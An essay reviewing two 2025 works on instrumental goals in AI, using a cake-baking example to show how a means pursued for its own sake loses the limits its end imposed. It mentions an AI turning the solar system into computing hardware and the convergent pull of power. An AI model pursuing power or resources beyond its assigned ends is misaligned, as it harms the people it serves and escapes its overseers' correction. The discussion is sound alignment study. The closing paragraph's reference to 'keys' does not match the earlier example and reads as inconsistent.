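*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) argues that developers should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them. Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity then explains why the system needs certain means: if it is to reach a given end, certain conditions have to hold. Fourie also allows for goals that arise by accident, from the way training, users and infrastructure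 interact. The argument is philosophical and proposes no method, but the conditional is important because an agent that has turned a means into an end pursues it whether or not it serves the original end.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes the unstated limits a means has because it serves an end. In its example, someone's only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and once the cake is done, they don't care if the oven melts. Partway through, they find they have no cocoa powder and go out to buy some. They must get it without ruining the oven, eggs or milk, because the cake needs those too. These limits disappear if getting cocoa is no longer tied to baking the cake.

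Suppose the baker has 10 dollars, cocoa costs 4 a packet and eggs cost 5. A baker who wants cocoa only for the cake buys one packet and the eggs, but one who has come to want cocoa for its own sake buys two packets and has too little left for the eggs, so there is no cake. The second baker no longer has a reason to stop at one packet or to save money for eggs. This helps explain why a small reward for a means can do so much damage, because the reward function makes the means attractive but leaves out the limits that the end placed on it.

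Wentworth and Lorell speculate about an AI that has only instrumental goals and no terminal goal. It would look after things that are useful for many purposes and avoid getting in the way of other projects. If this worked, the AI would be easier to live with and correct.

This approach has several problems. The limits protect only what the end requires. The baker has no reason to spare a neighbour's kitchen, and the AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware to prove a theorem was also pursuing the hardware as a means. The limits are also weak when more of the means is nearly always useful, as with power. An AI with only instrumental goals would still have to choose between them, and Tarsney's proof that no convergent goal can rank every set of options suggests that it would often have no basis for choosing unless somebody supplied an end.

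The contrast also depends on the baker having a single terminal goal. Most people who want a cake also want to keep their oven, so their other goals limit what they will do for the cake. An agent that came to value keys a little, among many other things, might lose less than the example suggests. How much it lost would depend on how strong the new desire was and how often the agent could satisfy it.
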